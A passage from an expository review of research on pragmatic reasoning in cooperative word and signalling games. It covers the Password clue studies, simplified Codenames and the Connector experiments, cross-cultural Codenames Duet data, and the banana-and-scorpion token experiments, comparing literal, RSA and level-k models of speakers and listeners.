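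The simulated listener learns from success and failure which strategies are worth the effort. The model lets listeners differ in how strongly failure counts against a strategy and how long they keep looking before guessing. The simulation reproduced the mixture of listener types and the improvement with practice that several earlier studies had found. In Mayn and Demberg's data, people who did well on Raven's Matrices, a non-verbal test of finding patterns, also tended to do well in the reference game. The simulation suggests this is because dropping a failed approach and continuing to try helps in both tasks.

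Duff and colleagues then tested the two settings on people in an experiment with a preregistered design and predictions. Listeners who searched longer for a solution made more pragmatic choices. The strength of negative feedback mattered less, and some of the simulation's exact predictions were wrong.

This account fits the variation between people better than a single RSA model does, and it explains why listeners who can reason about a speaker often don't. But it doesn't easily explain why 18 trials as a speaker made a difference when 24 trials as a listener didn't, since practice in listening should teach a listener to change strategy. It also makes the ability to reason about a speaker hard to test, because a poor score can always reflect a lack of effort. Duff and colleagues accept that reference games therefore can't measure this ability directly.

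## Password: choosing one clue for one word

In Password, an American television game that CBS first broadcast in 1961, the speaker might mean almost any word in English, whereas listeners in the coloured-shapes game could see every object the speaker could be referring to.

Two teams compete, each pairing a celebrity with a member of the public. One player on each team sees the secret word and gives their partner a one-word clue. The rules forbid gestures, invented words, and clues that contain any part of the secret word. If the partner guesses wrong, the other team tries the same word with its own clue. In the original version, a correct guess earned ten points on the first attempt and one point less on each later attempt. Everyone hears the earlier clues and wrong guesses, so only the first clue has to work by itself.

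### Two directions of association

A speaker can say what the secret word brings to mind, or look for a clue that will bring the secret word to the listener's mind. The two approaches often produce different clues because many associations run mostly one way. Sulik and Lupyan, in *Perspective taking in a novel signaling task*, use "bank" as an example. Their figures come from free-association data collected at the University of South Florida, in which each person gave one response:

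| Possible clue for "bank" | People who thought of the clue on reading "bank" | People who thought of "bank" on reading the clue |
|---|---|---|
| money | 80% | 2% |
| teller | 3% | 81% |

A speaker who says the first thing that comes to mind says "money", and a listener who does the same answers "cash" or something similar. "Teller" would get the right answer four times in five, but few speakers think of it.

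"Bank" and "dolphin" are asymmetric words. "Dolphin" makes people think of "mammal", but "mammal" makes them think of "animal". With a symmetric word, the strongest association runs both ways. "Day" brings "night" to mind and "night" brings "day" to mind, so two players can succeed without considering what the other is thinking. "Groom" is a good clue for "bride" for the same reason.

The listener can likewise either guess the word the clue brings to mind or try to work out which secret word would have made the speaker think of that clue.

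Sulik and Lupyan call an association forward if it runs from the word a player is given to the word the player produces, and backward if it runs the other way. The forward association therefore runs from the secret word to the clue for a speaker, and from the clue to the guess for a listener. In both roles, its strength measures how readily the word produced comes to the player's own mind.

### Forward and backward strategies as levels

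Sulik and Lupyan describe players as egocentric or allocentric (centred on the other person) and don't number the strategies, so the levels here are an interpretation of their terms. A level-0 speaker gives the strongest forward associate of the secret word, and a level-0 listener guesses the strongest forward associate of the clue. A level-1 speaker expects a level-0 listener, so they choose the clue with the highest backward strength. A level-1 listener expects a level-0 speaker, so they guess the word that most strongly brings the clue to mind.

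Nedergaard and Smith (2024), in *Are you thinking what I’m thinking?*, come close to making this translation themselves. They point out that reasoning about a partner who is reasoning about you could go on forever, and they stop it where the RSA model does, by assuming that the speaker imagines a listener who relies on forward association. Their example with the secret word "bird" gives four outcomes:

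| Speaker | Clue | Level-0 listener's guess | Level-1 listener's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | fly | plane | swatter |
| Level 1 | chirp | bird | cricket |

Only the pairing of a level-1 speaker with a level-0 listener succeeds. The level-1 listener expects a careless speaker, so it guesses wrong even when the clue is good. "Swatter" is an odd guess because it is unlikely to be the secret word. A proper best response would combine backward strength with how likely each word is to be the secret, as the RSA listener does with the prior P(r).

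A level-2 listener expects a level-1 speaker. Nedergaard and Smith argue that a listener who trusts the speaker to have found a good clue can go back to forward association. Let p(t | c) be the share of people who say the word t on reading the clue c. In the RSA model with α = 1 and no costs, a level-1 speaker who means t gives the clue c with probability p(t | c) / Z(t), where Z(t) is the sum of p(t | c′) over all possible clues c′. If all secret words are equally likely, the level-2 listener gives each word t a probability proportional to the same fraction, which matches forward association when Z(t) is the same for every word.

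A level-2 listener ranks guesses as a level-0 listener does, except that words with many good clues rank lower. On hearing "money", the level-2 listener is even less inclined than the level-0 listener to guess "bank", because a speaker who meant "bank" could have said "teller".

### Clues and guesses from the television show

In *Inference and communication in the game of Password*, Xu and Kemp (2010) used data from the show to test how well speakers and listeners anticipate each other. They modelled both players' choices as mixtures of forward and backward association, and took the association strengths from the South Florida data.

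Suppose, for example, that "money" and "teller" were the only possible clues for "bank". A speaker who chose between them in proportion to forward strength would say "money" 97 percent of the time. A speaker who used backward strength would say it 2 percent of the time, and one who weighted the two equally would say it 49 percent of the time. If the listener answered as people did in the free-association data, the forward speaker would succeed 5 percent of the time, the backward speaker 80 percent and the evenly mixed speaker 42 percent.

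Xu and Kemp tested three predictions. The first was that players are considerate, meaning that each takes the other's point of view into account. The second was that players are calibrated, meaning that each makes accurate assumptions about the other's strategy. A listener who hears "chirp" and works back to "cricket" is considerate but badly calibrated. The third was that players are collaborative, meaning that they share the mental effort about equally.

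Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018) found in *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* that similar mixtures of forward and backward association best explained the choices of speakers and listeners. If speakers had given the first clue that came to mind and left listeners to work out the word, the two mixtures should have differed.

Sharing the effort equally isn't obviously the best plan, though. In the "bird" example the pair wins only if the speaker makes all the effort, and in the simplified "bank" example the evenly mixed speaker does much worse than the backward one. Equal sharing makes more sense when a clue like "groom" is available, because it works in both directions and so succeeds whichever of the two strategies the listener uses. People also divide this kind of effort in other tasks. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, studied pairs in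 which one person could see things the other couldn't, and found that speakers helped listeners allow for the difference.

Xu and Kemp also found that communication tended to be less efficient under time pressure. On the show, that pressure most likely comes from the bonus round, in which one player originally had 60 seconds to convey five words. Finding a clue like "teller" takes longer than saying "money", so a hurried speaker might well fall back on forward association.

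### Sulik and Lupyan's experiments

Speakers in Sulik and Lupyan's laboratory had no time limit, but most still gave the forward clue. The experiments used 20 secret words, half symmetric and half asymmetric, and every asymmetric word had at least one good clue that people rarely thought of.

In the first experiment, 20 people read the same words and each tried to give the response that another person would give, without taking the role of speaker or listener. Fifteen of them answered "money" to "bank". In the second experiment, ten speakers wrote one-word clues and 80 listeners guessed the secret words. Later versions gave the speakers or listeners a short list to work from.

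| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Two people read the same word and try to give the same response | 46% |
| Speaker may give any clue, listener may guess any word | 30% |
| Speaker picks one of five clues, listener may guess any word | 50% |
| Speaker sees five possible secret words, listener may guess any word | 40% |
| Speaker and listener both see the five possible secret words | 72% |

In the open version of the clue-giving task, clues worked best when they had high backward strength for the speaker, the strength that matters to a level-0 listener. But speakers chose clues by forward strength, and backward strength had no detectable influence on their choices. The most popular clue for "bank" was "money". Listeners also followed forward association, so most speakers and listeners behaved as if they were at level 0. Symmetric words were easier, since a level-0 speaker gives good clues for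 them by accident.

The speakers did know better clues. When they had to choose among "money", "teller", "vault", "loan" and "safe", their choices followed backward strength, and success rose to 50 percent. Sulik and Lupyan suggest that a short list may encourage people to take the listener's view, that people may be able to judge a clue from the listener's side but struggle to think of a good one, or both.

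The second possibility is a problem for level-k models, which assume that a level-1 speaker compares every available clue. A speaker who can think of only "money", "account" and "loan" may choose among them by imagining the listener's reaction and still give a clue that looks like level 0. Nedergaard and Smith suggest that speakers use forward association to come up with candidates and backward association to evaluate them. A low level in the data might then reflect a poor search for clues and be weak evidence of how well the speaker understands the listener.

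The last version of Password in the table was closer to the coloured-shapes game. Both players saw "bank", "cash", "fund", "wallet" and "profit", and the speaker had to point to "bank". The 72 percent success rate was well above the 20 percent expected from random guessing. One speaker's clue was "building" and another's was "pig", presumably for piggy bank. After each clue, nine out of ten listeners chose "bank", although neither clue is strongly associated with it. "Building" works because nothing else on the list is a building. Association strength predicted very little of what listeners chose in this version, so a model that mixes forward and backward strengths would fail to explain much of what these players were doing.

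Sulik and Lupyan repeated the main experiments with 200 speakers and 400 listeners. Speakers in the open task again relied on forward strength, and a short list of clues again helped. They also found a backward effect with one of the three sets of association data, but it was about a sixth the size of the forward effect. The difference between matching a stranger's response and giving a clue was no longer reliable once the analysis allowed its size to vary from word to word. Telling speakers that the listener would see the same list of possible words had no consistent effect on how much they considered the listener.

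### Learning from wrong guesses

The players in these experiments never found out whether a clue had worked, so Sulik and Lupyan had pairs play with four kinds of feedback in *Success in Signaling*. Each word came up only once, so players could improve only by getting better at the game in general. They improved on symmetric words with every kind of feedback, but on asymmetric words only when the speaker learned what the listener had guessed. For these words, it didn't help to tell speakers only that a guess was wrong, or to tell listeners the right answer.

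We would expect this if the speaker's first thoughts are the obstacle. A speaker who learns that the clue "money" led to the guess "cash" can see the mistake, but the listener has less to correct.

Nedergaard and Smith found much less learning. In their first experiment, 20 pairs of students in Edinburgh typed clues and guesses from separate booths, swapping roles after every word, for up to 120 words. After each guess, both players saw the secret word and the guess. Pairs succeeded on 27 to 37 percent of words in each of the six rounds, with no upward trend. They answered faster over time, but their clues didn't get better. Taking a turn as the speaker had helped listeners in the coloured-shapes game, so it is surprising that swapping roles so often didn't help here. Sulik and Lupyan's pairs had played face to face, and some of them may have learned to show their partner what kind of clue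 was coming.

The second experiment used only asymmetric words with good clues available. After a wrong guess, players also saw what most people would have guessed from the clue and which clue would have been best. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Nedergaard and Smith (2020) reported that players now succeeded on about two-thirds of words. Their clues had slightly higher backward strength in later rounds, and success also rose, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance. The clues also became rarer, and once the analysis controlled for rarity, the round number explained nothing more. The best clues shown after mistakes included "origami", "eczema" and "bubonic", so players may have learned to prefer unusual words. In a third experiment, the richer feedback produced no improvement with the original set of words.

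### Why the show and the laboratory might differ

Xu and Kemp found that speakers on the television show considered the listener, while Sulik and Lupyan found that online speakers were mostly egocentric. The choice of target words may explain part of the difference. Sulik and Lupyan chose half of their words so that the two strategies would lead to different clues, which the show's producers had no reason to do. When a word is symmetric, speakers give the same clue whether or not they think about the listener.

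The players' situations were also very different. Contestants on the show sat opposite a partner, played for money and heard every wrong guess immediately, so a speaker whose clue "money" had just failed had good reason to try another. Sulik and Lupyan's speakers earned a dollar for writing 20 clues to someone they would never hear from. Many of the show's celebrities had played before, and producers presumably liked contestants who were good at the game. One of Sulik and Lupyan's speakers was good at finding clues that suited the listener, and producers would probably have invited that person back.

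The laboratory evidence is also mixed. In Nedergaard and Smith's first experiment, the clues averaged about 0.09 in backward strength and 0.06 in forward strength, while the best available clues averaged 0.16. These numbers are lower than those for "bank" partly because this association data records up to three responses per person, so a word that everyone gives may score only about a third. Nedergaard and Smith conclude that their players took their partner's perspective quite well from the start but didn't improve. Since these students also had a live partner and heard about their mistakes, the conditions of play probably account for some of the gap between the two earlier studies.

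### How much a mixture reveals about depth

Xu and Kemp's matched mixtures are consistent with players taking each other's perspective, but they don't show which level the players reason at. An even mixture could come from speakers who all weigh both directions equally or from a group split between level 0 and level 1. The group averages from the coloured-shapes game have the same ambiguity.

Even a single player's level is hard to infer from the direction of association. A forward guess may come from a level-0 listener, or from a level-2 listener who trusts the speaker. Forward clues are also ambiguous, because a level-2 speaker who expects a level-1 listener chooses words that the secret word brings to mind, like a level-0 speaker, though only those that few other words bring to mind as strongly.

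A backward clue is better evidence that the speaker considered the listener, but a speaker who has learned to choose the rarest word that comes to mind will also give clues like "bubonic" for "plague", without imagining the listener's reaction. Agreement between the two players' mixtures also doesn't prove that either has an accurate idea of the other's strategy, because people with the same vocabulary and habits might agree anyway.

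Sulik and Lupyan likewise report that a short list of possible secret words made speakers somewhat more considerate, but that they couldn't tell whether a few speakers had changed a lot or all had changed a little. To separate these possibilities for Password, as Franke and Degen did for their robots and monsters, researchers would need many clues from each speaker, all for words on which the two directions disagree.

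## Simplified Codenames played by people

In Codenames, the listener can see every word the speaker might mean, as in the coloured-shapes game, but clues work by association, as in Password. The speaker also has to give one clue for several words, which makes a good clue harder to find. Researchers who study how people play usually remove the assassin and the rival team and give the speaker two target words at a time.

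Shen and colleagues found that literal models predicted speakers and listeners better than pragmatic ones. But Kumar and colleagues, the source of the LION, TIGER and SNAKE example, concluded that a pragmatic model explained both roles best.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Shen and colleagues recruited 1,460 people online, and each played 20 rounds as a speaker or a listener. Speakers saw a few nouns, two of them marked as targets, and chose one adjective from a short list as a clue for both. Listeners saw the nouns and one adjective, and chose two nouns. Participants thought they had a partner, but speakers and listeners took part separately and never learned whether a clue had worked.

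The models needed association strengths between words. The most successful of the four measures tested simply compares how often an adjective appears next to a noun in a large collection of books with how common the adjective is overall. For the targets "heart" and "phone", this measure favoured "empty", while a word embedding favoured "insane". People strongly preferred "empty".

A literal listener chooses pairs of nouns in proportion to the product of the adjective's strengths for the two nouns, and a literal speaker chooses adjectives in the same way. The pragmatic listener adds the RSA steps to the literal listener, and the pragmatic speaker adds them to the literal speaker. Shen and colleagues call both pragmatic versions level 1, but they are at level 2 if the literal versions count as level 0.

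In the third experiment, the literal and pragmatic listeners each predicted people's most common answer in 54 percent of rounds. The literal speaker did so in 43 percent and the pragmatic speaker in 44 percent. The models mostly agreed on these rounds, so their similar scores give little evidence about which kind of model better describes people.

For the fourth experiment, a computer searched for rounds on which literal and pragmatic models disagreed. It scored each possible round by how much people's answers were likely to reveal about which model was right. From the best 60 sets of words, Shen and colleagues kept the 40 on which people felt most confident. Each set had three nouns and three adjectives, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The table shows how often each model's favourite answer was also people's favourite, with the rank correlation between the model's ordering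 of the answers and people's in brackets:

| Model | Listeners | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.744 (0.551) | 0.652 (0.378) |
| Pragmatic, α = 0.1 | 0.470 (0.159) | 0.478 (0.069) |
| Pragmatic, α = 1 | 0.521 (0.184) | 0.496 (0.105) |
| Pragmatic, α = 5 | 0.547 (0.242) | 0.496 (0.144) |

The literal models did much better than the pragmatic models at every value of α. When Shen and colleagues replaced their association measure with one from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense links between concepts, the pragmatic models did poorly for the same reason.

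### How renormalising magnifies small differences

Shen and colleagues blame the repeated renormalising in the RSA equations. At each step, the model rescales a row or column of numbers to add up to 1, and this can turn a tiny difference into a decisive one. They illustrate the problem with the adjectives "dying" and "violent". These invented strengths show how it works with two pairs of nouns:

| Clue | history + performance | wedding + performance |
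|---|---|---|
| dying | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| violent | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A literal listener who hears "dying" chooses history and performance 94 percent of the time, because "dying" scores 0.30 with that pair and only 0.02 with wedding and performance. The pragmatic listener works out how often a speaker would say "dying" for each pair. With α = 1, a speaker who means history and performance finds the two adjectives about equally good and says "dying" 49 percent of the time. For a speaker who means wedding and performance, both adjectives fit poorly, but "dying" is twice as strong as "violent", so they say it 79 percent of the time. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the wedding pair a probability of 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.49), or 62 percent.

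The reversal depends entirely on the difference between 0.02 and 0.01, which few people would notice. Shen and colleagues suggest that such a small difference won't lead people to override a direct association.

Lowering α doesn't solve the problem. At α = 0.1, the wedding pair still leads with 52 percent, and at zero the listener guesses at random. In the coloured-shapes game, setting α to zero gives the literal listener, because the speaker never uses a word that doesn't fit. In simplified Codenames, every adjective fits every pair a little, so no value of α turns the pragmatic listener into the literal one. A model that combined the two listeners, for instance by using the direct association as a prior, might have done better than either, but Shen and colleagues did not test one.

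The same arithmetic gives a sensible answer on the LION, TIGER and SNAKE board. "Dangerous" fits all three pairs equally well, so a listener who infers that SNAKE must be a target doesn't have to choose a pair that fits the clue less well. In the "dying" example, by contrast, the listener has to abandon the only pair the clue fits well.

Players also had little success in these rounds. Shen and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen speaker and listener would have understood each other 39 percent of the time in the fourth experiment, against 33 percent for guessing. Perhaps the words gave players little to work with, or perhaps pragmatic reasoning would have helped but people didn't use it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Shen and colleagues accept that people who spend 20 to 30 seconds on a question may be giving their first instinct.

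### Connector

In *Semantic Memory Search and Retrieval in a Novel Cooperative Word Game*, Kumar, Steyvers and Balota (2021) designed a game called Connector in which the speaker can use any single word as a clue. They analysed the games of 75 pairs of students who didn't know each other. Both players saw the same board of 20 words. The speaker also saw which two were the targets and typed a clue, and the listener, in the next room, named two words. If the listener was wrong, the speaker saw the guess and could give up to two more clues, one at a time. Each pair played 30 rounds on ten boards.

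A random guess would succeed about once in 190 attempts, since 20 words make 190 pairs. Listeners found both targets on the first attempt in 41 percent of rounds and within three attempts in 87 percent. First attempts succeeded 69 percent of the time when the targets were closely related, such as "happy" and "sad", but 21 percent when they were distant, such as "cave" and "knight". For "exam" and "algebra", 71 percent of speakers said "math", while the most popular clues for "cave" and "knight" were "dark" and "dragon", with 18 percent each.

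Speakers adjust their second clues to their partners' guesses. For the targets "beginning" and "brake", one speaker said "stop". The listener found only "brake", and the speaker then said "start". Kumar and colleagues found that when a listener found one target, the next clue was usually closer in meaning to the other target. This adjustment doesn't require recursive reasoning, because the speaker can see which word is missing.

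### Three models of the speaker

Kumar and colleagues fitted models to the first clue in each round, so the fits don't depend on these corrections. All their models use the cosine similarity s(c, w) between a clue c and a word w. The target-only speaker favors clues with a high product s(c, w₁) × s(c, w₂) for the two targets. A second speaker also penalizes similarity to the other 18 words.

The pragmatic speaker imagines a literal listener, called G0, who chooses pairs according to

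G0(pair | c) ∝ exp[s(c, w₁) × s(c, w₂)].

The speaker then chooses clues according to

S1(c | pair) ∝ exp[α × log G0(pair | c) − κ × cost(c)].

Here α is the rationality parameter, which Kumar and colleagues call β, and κ sets how strongly the speaker avoids uncommon words. This is a level-1 speaker. The models chose from about 12,000 possible clues.

The similarities came from Small World of Words, a large collection of free associations; GloVe, a word embedding; and BERT, a language model that Kumar and colleagues used only to obtain a fixed vector for each word. They compared models mainly by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to people's actual choices. Values closer to zero are better. Top-5 accuracy is the share of actual clues that the model ranked in its top five.

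| Similarities from | Target-only: log-likelihood | Pragmatic: log-likelihood | Target-only: top-5 | Pragmatic: top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | −13,204 | −12,896 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GloVe | −15,773 | −15,991 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| BERT | −18,637 | −17,533 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The pragmatic speaker with word associations had the best log-likelihood, 308 higher than the target-only speaker. Over the roughly 2,250 rounds played by the 75 pairs, that makes a typical clue about 15 percent more probable under the pragmatic speaker. Its lead in top-5 accuracy was within the margin of error, and it ranked people's actual clues slightly lower on average (361st against 336th). With GloVe, the target-only speaker did better on every measure.

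Even the lead in log-likelihood may have little to do with imagining a listener. The logarithm of G0 is the product for the two targets minus a term that depends on every pair on the board. When the products are small, this term is close to a constant plus the average product. The pragmatic speaker then scores a clue by how much better it fits the targets than it fits the average pair, which a speaker could do without thinking about a listener. Kumar and colleagues note that the pragmatic speaker's predictions were similar to those of the speaker who considers the whole board.

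The pragmatic speaker also has an advantage because it is the only speaker model with a penalty for uncommon words. People who type the first clue they think of will tend to choose common words whether or not they consider the listener. A fair test would give the target-only speaker the same penalty.

Word associations did much better than the other sources, perhaps partly because Connector resembles the free-association task that produced them. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest treating the association data as a ceiling when judging models built from text.

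### Literal and pragmatic listeners

The pragmatic listener in Connector is at level 2 and responds to the pragmatic speaker. For listeners, top-5 accuracy is the share of people's actual guesses that are among the five pairs a model ranks highest.

| Similarities from | Literal: log-likelihood | Pragmatic: log-likelihood | Literal: top-5 | Pragmatic: top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | −10,144 | −6,665 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
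| GloVe | −8,141 | −10,344 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| BERT | −9,385 | −10,469 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With word associations, the pragmatic listener did much better than the literal listener on log-likelihood but worse on top-5 accuracy. It also ranked people's actual guesses 20th on average, compared with ninth for the literal listener. With GloVe and BERT, the pragmatic listener did worse on log-likelihood, although Kumar and colleagues write that it fit better with all three sources.

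A misprint may explain the contradiction. Under its formula, the literal listener G0 is barely better than random. Even if a clue had a similarity of 1 to both targets and zero to everything else, G0 would choose the right pair only 1.4 percent of the time. But the table's GloVe figure for the literal listener implies an average probability of 2.7 percent over about 2,250 first guesses. If the table swaps the literal and pragmatic figures for both GloVe and BERT, the corrected figures would agree with the formula and the text.

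Log-likelihood is a poor test here of whether listeners reason about speakers. A model can score worse because it spreads probability too evenly, even if it ranks the pairs correctly. The pragmatic listener uses the speaker model's α, which is high (25 with word associations) and makes its predictions much more concentrated. The literal listener has no such parameter. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fit the listener's parameters separately. Top-5 accuracy and average rank depend only on the order of the pairs, so more concentrated predictions don't improve them. The literal listener did better on both measures with word associations.

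### Keeping the first idea

Nobody can consider all 12,000 clues, and Kovacs, Wilson and Kumar (2022), in *Fast and frugal memory search for communication*, studied how many clues people do consider. They had 53 pairs play a version of Connector in which speakers had to type three to eight candidate clues, as they came to mind, before choosing one to send. Listeners had to click on three to eight words before making their two final guesses.

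Speakers sent their first candidate more than half the time and rarely chose later ones. Listeners also tended to keep the first two words they clicked. The extra step doesn't seem to have changed the game much, since accuracy and clues were similar to those in the original experiment. Speakers typed their first candidate about 16 seconds sooner than the original speakers sent a clue, which suggests that they were typing words as they came to mind.

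These results support a rival account called take-the-first, which psychologists developed to explain quick decisions in settings such as sport. In this account, the target words bring related words to mind, usually the most strongly related first. The speaker takes an early one that seems good enough and stops searching. This works when the first word is also a good clue, as "cat" is for "lion" and "tiger". If the clue is ambiguous, the listener has to work out which words the speaker meant.

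A speaker's first idea works less well when it fits only one of the targets. For "army" and "drum", one speaker's first candidate, "instrument", failed. Another speaker thought of "rhythm", "marching" and "band", sent "marching", and succeeded. For moderately related pairs like this one, later candidates led to somewhat higher success, while for closely related pairs the first candidate did better. The least related pairs showed no reliable difference.

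Kovacs and colleagues also looked at whether speakers strayed from the obvious ideas. For each pair of targets, they collected every word that any speaker had typed first. Speakers who moved outside this group were more likely to fail. But by definition the group contains the words that come to mind most readily, so a word outside it is likely to be unusual and harder for a listener to interpret, however the speaker arrived at it.

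Take-the-first and level-1 reasoning are also compatible. A speaker might send their first idea after checking that a listener would understand it. More than 40 percent of final clues were not the speaker's first candidate, so people evidently compared options some of the time. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have finished searching before they began to type, in which case the first candidate they typed would already be a considered choice.

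If speakers search this briefly, a listener has good reason to take clues literally. The pragmatic listener in Connector becomes less likely to choose a pair when the vocabulary contains better clues for it than the one given. But a speaker who considered three words may never have thought of those better clues, so their absence reveals little about which pair the speaker meant.

### Why the studies disagree

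The studies disagree about listeners mostly because they measure fit differently. Shen and colleagues scored models by their top-ranked answer and by rank correlation, which depend only on how a model orders the answers. On the comparable measures in Connector, the literal listener also fit better when the similarities came from word associations or GloVe. The pragmatic listener fit better only on log-likelihood, where the comparison was lopsided.

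For speakers, the choice of rounds matters more. Shen and colleagues picked rounds on which a pragmatic model differs most from direct association, including cases like "dying", where pragmatic reasoning gives a strange answer. A pragmatic model could fail on such rounds and still be right about ordinary ones. Connector has the opposite weakness, because most of its boards contained few words that competed with the targets. A speaker who ignored the other words would usually give the same clue as one who considered them. The best-fitting version of the speaker model that subtracts points for other words put nearly all the weight on the targets.

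The two studies also tested different speakers. The pragmatic speaker in Connector is at level 1 and says "cat" instead of "dangerous" because it imagines a literal listener. The one in Shen and colleagues' experiment is at level 2 and imagines a listener who is already reasoning about speakers. Their result therefore isn't evidence against level-1 speakers, who were the most common type in Franke and Degen's experiment with robots and monsters.

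The freedom to choose any clue is a less likely explanation. In Sulik and Lupyan's version of Password, speakers considered the listener more when they chose from a short list, so the fixed lists in Shen and colleagues' experiment should have favoured the pragmatic speaker, but it lost. Open choice does make the models harder to test. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can list every possible clue in Codenames Duet, so researchers can't calculate exactly what an ideal player would do. A model of Connector has to assume a vocabulary, and its predictions depend on which alternatives that vocabulary contains.

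Feedback probably matters least. Players in Connector had a live partner and saw the results, which might have encouraged them to think about each other. But they had three attempts at each pair, so they could recover from a hasty first clue. In Password, Nedergaard and Smith found that pairs who saw the result of every round didn't improve.

A better test would use ordinary boards and change only the words that compete with the targets. The lecture slides *Social Cognition* describe four experiments by Kumar and Hawkins (2025), some of which did this. In one, speakers rated clues for boards where strong competitors had replaced some of the words. In another, pairs played on altered boards and listed candidates before choosing. Speakers responded to both how well a clue would pick out the targets and how easily it came to mind.

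Kumar and Hawkins's model combines the two accounts. Mental searches spread out from each target word and meet at possible clues, and the speaker then chooses among them partly by level-k reasoning about the listener. Nedergaard and Smith proposed a similar process for Password. The model explains why speakers can consider the listener and still send their first idea most of the time.

### Players with different backgrounds

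All these models give every player the same associations, although a word can suggest different things to different people. *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* (Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues, 2023) introduces Cultural Codes, a dataset for studying these differences. It contains 794 games of Codenames Duet with 7,703 turns by 153 players, along with survey answers about the players' demographics, personalities, and moral and political views. The games used 100 abstract words with several meanings, chosen so that players would interpret them differently. In one example, the speaker gave the clue "slip" for "fall" and "drop", but the listener thought of a piece of paper and chose "receipt" and "check".

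Pairs won only 199 of the 794 games. Speakers targeted an average of 1.24 words per clue, so at least three-quarters of the clues targeted a single word. This makes the data closer to Password with a visible board than to Connector.

Shaikh and colleagues trained language models to predict what players would do, with and without the survey answers. The models had to reproduce the speaker's clue, the listener's guesses, and whether the listener would find the intended word. For each task, this table compares the best model without background information with the best one that had it:

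| Task | Without background | With background | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's clue (exact match) | 23.9% | 26.5% | Moral and political views |
| Listener's guesses (word overlap) | 65.0% | 67.3% | Age, country and native language |
| Whether the listener succeeds (F1 score, chance 0.50) | 0.57 | 0.67 | Personality |

Models given background information sometimes produced more specific clues than models without it. For "bond", the clue changed from "connection" to "james", and for "undertaker", it changed from "funeral" to "wrestler".

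The gains in predicting clues and guesses are small, and each is the best of five sets of background information. Some sets made predictions worse. Knowing only age, country and native language reduced the score for predicting success from 0.57 to 0.55 in the model that later reached 0.67. The test data for each task came from about 15 speakers, too few to represent many backgrounds. Shaikh and colleagues examined 100 generated clues and found that the survey answers had made no difference to 43. Their models don't assume recursive reasoning, so the results show that background helps to predict play, but not whether players considered their partner's background.

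In a level-k model, these differences belong at level 0, in the literal listener's word associations. *Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) tested this by training word embeddings on the guesses of particular groups in Cultural Codes. An embedding trained on players with graduate degrees predicted 60 percent of the guesses of other players with graduate degrees, compared with 51 percent for one trained on everyone else. Splitting players by age made no such difference.

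They then built a level-1 speaker with several literal listeners, one for each level of education. After every guess, the speaker updates a running score for how well each listener would have predicted that guess, and chooses the next clue for the listener with the highest score. In simulated games on 100 boards, a level-1 speaker with one fixed listener won more often than a literal speaker, and the speaker that adapted to its partner won more often still. The partners in these games were an embedding trained on players without a degree and the language model Llama 2, so whether people would benefit from such a speaker remains untested.

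## Marking boxes with tokens: cooperation without step-by-step recursion

In the games so far, a level-0 player could fall back on the ordinary meaning of a clue. "Blue" fits blue things, and "cat" goes with "lion". A blank token has no ordinary meaning, so the players have to give it one. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) studied how partners who can't talk settle on a token's meaning, and concluded that people do it without predicting each other step by step.

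### Bananas, scorpions and tokens

Two players see the same computer scene from opposite sides. It contains three boxes, each holding a banana or a scorpion, and the pair tries to uncover as many bananas as possible while avoiding scorpions. Only the speaker (the sender in the paper) can see into the boxes, and only the listener (the receiver) can open them. The speaker can communicate only by placing tokens on the boxes. The listener then breaks boxes open, using one ax for each.

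Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not where they are. On half the trials, a wall hides the shadows from the listener, and the speaker can see that it does. Misyak and colleagues also varied the numbers of bananas, tokens and axes, each between one and two, which together with the wall made 16 kinds of trial.

When there was one banana and one token, speakers put the token on the banana at least 95 percent of the time. The more revealing trials had two bananas and one scorpion. If the speaker has one token and the listener has two axes, marking the scorpion locates both bananas, provided the listener knows to open the other two boxes, whereas marking a banana locates only that banana. Misyak and colleagues call this an inversion trial because the token means "avoid this" instead of "open this". Three other kinds of trial each differed from it in one respect.

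| Trial (two bananas, one scorpion) | Speaker marked the scorpion, live play | Speaker marked the scorpion, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion: one token, two axes, no wall | 91% | 56% |
| Two tokens | 2% | 0% |
| Wall | 48% | 23% |
| One ax | 32% | 38% |

When speakers didn't mark the scorpion, they nearly always marked a banana, or both bananas if they had two tokens.

In the live experiment, 22 students each played 64 trials, half as speaker and half as listener. They had a new anonymous partner on every trial and saw what was in the boxes the listener opened. All four practice trials had one banana and one token, so practice could only have encouraged them to mark the banana. Even so, on the first inversion trial, the most common choice was to mark the scorpion for speakers and to open the unmarked boxes for listeners, so players can't have learned the rule gradually from wins and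 losses.

In the second experiment, participants had no live partners or feedback. Sixteen students placed tokens, and 16 others interpreted them on another day. On inversion trials, the listeners opened both unmarked boxes 45 percent of the time, treated the token as marking a banana 33 percent of the time, and did something else on the rest.

Misyak and colleagues report how often players used each signal, but not how often pairs succeeded. A computer matched signals to listeners at random, so multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of their success. Speaker and listener followed the same rule on about 39 percent of inversion trials (0.56 × 0.45 + 0.42 × 0.33). On another 18 percent, the speaker marked the scorpion and the listener took the token to mark a banana.

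Individual speakers also differed widely. Each speaker in the second experiment had four inversion trials, and the reported standard error implies that individual rates of marking the scorpion had a standard deviation of about 0.4. If all 16 speakers had been 56 percent likely to mark it, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.25. Some speakers evidently marked the scorpion almost every time, while others hardly ever did.

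### The rule they would have agreed on

Misyak and colleagues call their explanation joint inference, in which both players work out the most sensible rule from what they openly share. It is closely related to virtual bargaining, a theory that Chater and several colleagues set out in a series of papers, in which people imagine what they would have agreed if they had been able to talk, and then each does their part. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) applies the theory to the tokens.

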